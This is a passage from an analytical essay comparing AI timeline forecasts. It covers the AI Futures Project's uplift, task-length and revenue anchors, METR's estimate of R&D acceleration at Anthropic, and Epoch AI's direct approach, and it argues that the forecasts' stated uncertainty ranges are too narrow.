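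Another reader proposed testing the brain project's method on the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worm brains for a day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or $3. The reader asked why nobody had produced a convincing worm if the method works for people. Kokotajlo replied that small nervous systems are probably harder to imitate per neuron, and that he thought this project was the least likely of the five to work, though its odds were still better than even. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to the language model project, which developers went on to build.

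### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo's group later replaced his thought experiment with a model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says brain-based forecasts have "a surprisingly good track record", but argues that AI systems now provide better evidence about the compute requirement than brains do. The model works in four steps.

1. Choose a milestone. The first is an automated coder, an AI so good that a leading developer would sooner dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
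2. Estimate the effective compute that an automated coder requires.
3. Project the growth of effective compute, allowing for AI that speeds up its own development. Faster coding helps until researchers run short of compute for experiments.
4. Run many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and count how many reach the milestone by each date.

The anchors enter only at the second step. One of the modellers told a critic that biological anchors could do the same job there.

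The original anchor was the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The model converts the dates of METR's measurements into effective compute, then extends the curve until it reaches the task length an automated coder would need to handle. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it's unclear whether any finite length would be enough. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his threshold from three years to one because a new model had impressed him, whereas one of his colleagues had estimated 130 years.

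Going from a task length of one year to 130 years takes seven doublings. If task length doubles every four to seven months, that is 28 to 49 months. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the two thresholds are 2.5 to 4.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute apart. The group thinks growth will probably be steeper at long task lengths, which would shrink the gap, but forecasters disagree about that too.

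Because of these problems, Lifland and his colleagues now give the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's engineers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, an automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

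The full model represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve in effective compute, fitted to both present uplift and its rate of growth. The requirement is the effective compute at which, on this curve, AI can do all coding tasks.

For the revenue anchor, the group relates the leading developer's annual revenue to its score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster guesses how much a company would earn when it first has an automated coder, then uses this relationship to find the corresponding score. The index is rising about 15 points a year, so each factor of ten in the guess corresponds to about a year of progress, or 1.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Someone who couldn't choose between $1 trillion and $100 trillion would be unsure of the effective compute needed by a little over two orders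 of magnitude.

The slope is also uncertain. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At fivefold a year, near the low end of what Lifland and his colleagues expect, the same hundredfold disagreement comes to about three orders of magnitude. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company spends serving customers, neither of which measures ability.

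The three anchors are less independent than Kokotajlo suggested when he found it striking that they gave him "basically the same answer, independently". One person chose the inputs for all three, and they share the same projected growth in effective compute. The group admits it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing, and one author had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own inputs for it.

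### How large is the uplift?

The uplift anchor needs two measurements, and the available figures for both conflict. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because one model in the comparison was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then raised it to five, partly in deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower. Starting from an uplift of 2, shortening the doubling time from five months to two would produce an automated coder in under nine months instead of 21.

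The present level is even more disputed. The table keeps Kokotajlo's doubling time and his threshold of 20, and changes only the starting point.

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Wait for an automated coder | Further effective compute, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study of developers | 44 months | 4.0 |
| 1.2 | High end of that study | 33 months | 3.0 |
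| 1.3 | OpenAI survey, as one critic converts it | 30 months | 2.7 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 21 months | 1.9 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months | 1.2 |
| 12 | Informal polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | 4 months | 0.4 |

This one input alone produces a spread of 3.6 orders of magnitude. Some of that is real variation, because the figures cover different people, dates and kinds of work. METR also thought its study was biased downward, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part.

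The high figures come from people estimating their own productivity. METR (2026), in its review of an Anthropic risk report, judged that a staff survey provided little evidence, citing the survey's sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Tadepalli (2026) tests the high figures in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree.

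OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a survey about such trade-offs. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its compute to keep the newest AI, which he converts to a speed-up of about 1.3x. This probably understates the total speed-up from AI, because the survey compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older but capable model, rather than with working without AI.

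An increase in code output doesn't show how much AI speeds up the work as a whole. One reader responded to an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR that easier coding had let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. If half of a job isn't coding, and that half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double the output.

### The November dates

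The group's forecast moved sharply after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

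They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a company's human researchers redundant, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Their methods for the first milestone give these central dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
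| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about sixteen months, or 1.5 orders of magnitude if effective compute grows 12-fold a year. That is far less than the thirteen orders between Cotra's lowest and highest medians. But the dates are central estimates, each with its own uncertainty, and several rely on the same evidence from one company.

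That evidence is hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold if other developers' models are included. Tadepalli proposes faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments as a rival cause. METR did not rule this out, though it did rule out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation. He cites a model in which doubling the growth of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

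Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that small changes in an exponential's acceleration can move the date a great deal. A later arrival is therefore quite possible even if METR is right about current AI performance.

### Telling a model's text from a person's

Epoch AI's "direct approach" instead measures how well a judge can tell a model's writing from a person's. If nobody can distinguish a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model can presumably do the intellectual work that goes into them. A model that fails this test might still be transformative, so the compute needed to pass it is an upper bound on what transformative AI requires.

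The calculation starts from a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Some loss is unavoidable because people are unpredictable. The rest, *g*, is the relative entropy between human text and the model's predictions, per token. A perfect judge reading human text gains *g* units of evidence from each token on average, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about

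tokens needed = ln(100) / g = 4.6 / g

Larger training runs reduce *g* in a fairly regular way. According to DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law, *g* is about 0.22 for a well-designed run of 10^24 FLOP and shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. A perfect judge would therefore catch the 10^24 FLOP model after about 21 tokens. For a 10,000-token paper to pass, *g* would have to fall about 480-fold, which takes 17.5 more orders of magnitude of compute.

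Human judges are much worse than perfect ones, so the method allows them more text. The table gives the approximate training compute at which the judge would fail.

| Length of text | Perfect judge | Judge who needs 10 times as much text | Judge who needs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 10^35 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| 10,000 tokens | 3 × 10^41 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
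| 100,000 tokens | 10^48 FLOP | 3 × 10^41 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP |

Each factor of ten in either input adds 6.5 orders of magnitude to the compute requirement. Someone who thinks the text should be between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens long, and that people need 10 to 100 times as much text as a perfect judge, gets a range from 10^28 to 3 × 10^41 FLOP. This range spans about thirteen orders of magnitude, and its ends coincidentally fall close to the lowest and highest of Cotra's medians. It is so wide because, when a quantity falls this slowly with compute, modest uncertainty about the target becomes enormous uncertainty about the requirement.

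The scaling law also has to hold far outside the range where researchers measured it. It estimates unavoidable loss at 1.69, but a 10,000-token paper would need *g* to be below 0.005 even with the less perceptive of the first two judges, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate would be larger than the *g* required. Epoch AI combines the requirement with adjustable projections for investment, hardware prices and algorithms, and describes the result as most similar to Cotra's report, which it does resemble at least in width.

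### Better evidence, or fewer admitted doubts?

| Anchor | Disputed inputs | Spread of the requirement, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Which of Cotra's medians applies | 13 |
| Direct approach | Length of text and skill of the judge, each uncertain tenfold | 13 |
| Task length | Threshold of 1 year or 130 years | 2.5 to 4.4 |
| Uplift | Present uplift of 1.04 to 12 | 3.6 |
| Revenue | Threshold uncertain a hundredfold | 2 to 3 |

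The ranges in the last three rows are narrower partly because those forecasts extrapolate less far, and an error in the trend matters less over two orders of magnitude than over ten. In 2020 Cotra extrapolated from systems she compared with bees to systems that could transform the economy. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from AI that already does much of a programmer's work to AI that does all of it.

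Unlike the evolution anchor, these anchors can also be tested long before the final date. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scored the AI 2027 scenario and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later revised to 75%.

But the measurements may not describe the work that matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR task lengths with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the threshold for an automated coder refers to ordinary office work, correcting for that gap takes another five doublings, or roughly two to three orders of magnitude. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are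 improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

The group's record is the best evidence that its ranges are too narrow. Less than three months before the November update, even its most aggressive forecast put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November below 4%. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast loses more than 4.6 bits, which is more than Cotra's could lose relative to the log-uniform prior for any arrival date.

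The central dates have also shifted considerably. In April 2025 the group used its model to forecast a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. By December the forecast was 2032, mostly because the modellers had changed the model, and by late 2026 the group expected something stronger than a coder in 2027. At 12-fold annual growth, a swing of about five years amounts to more than five orders of magnitude. That swing is a better guide to the uncertainty than the sixteen-month gap between November's methods. Lifland's personal forecast in December 2025 was suitably wide, with a 10% chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

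Suppose five orders of magnitude is a fair width. The log-uniform prior still covers about eleven orders of magnitude, from today's largest training runs to 10^41 FLOP, so narrowing that range to five adds about one bit of information. That is more than twice what Cotra's anchors added in 2020, and most of it reflects real evidence about existing systems.

Measured AI performance is evidence about automated AI research, which is a nearer target than transformative AI. Tadepalli argues that automating AI research may not lead quickly to AI that surpasses experts in every field, because other fields might not have enough data. METR's report doesn't cover that step. The AI Futures Project thinks superhuman AI researchers would solve such problems. A reader who disagrees with the AI Futures Project can accept 2027 for automated AI research and still have little idea how much more compute a transformative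 system needs.
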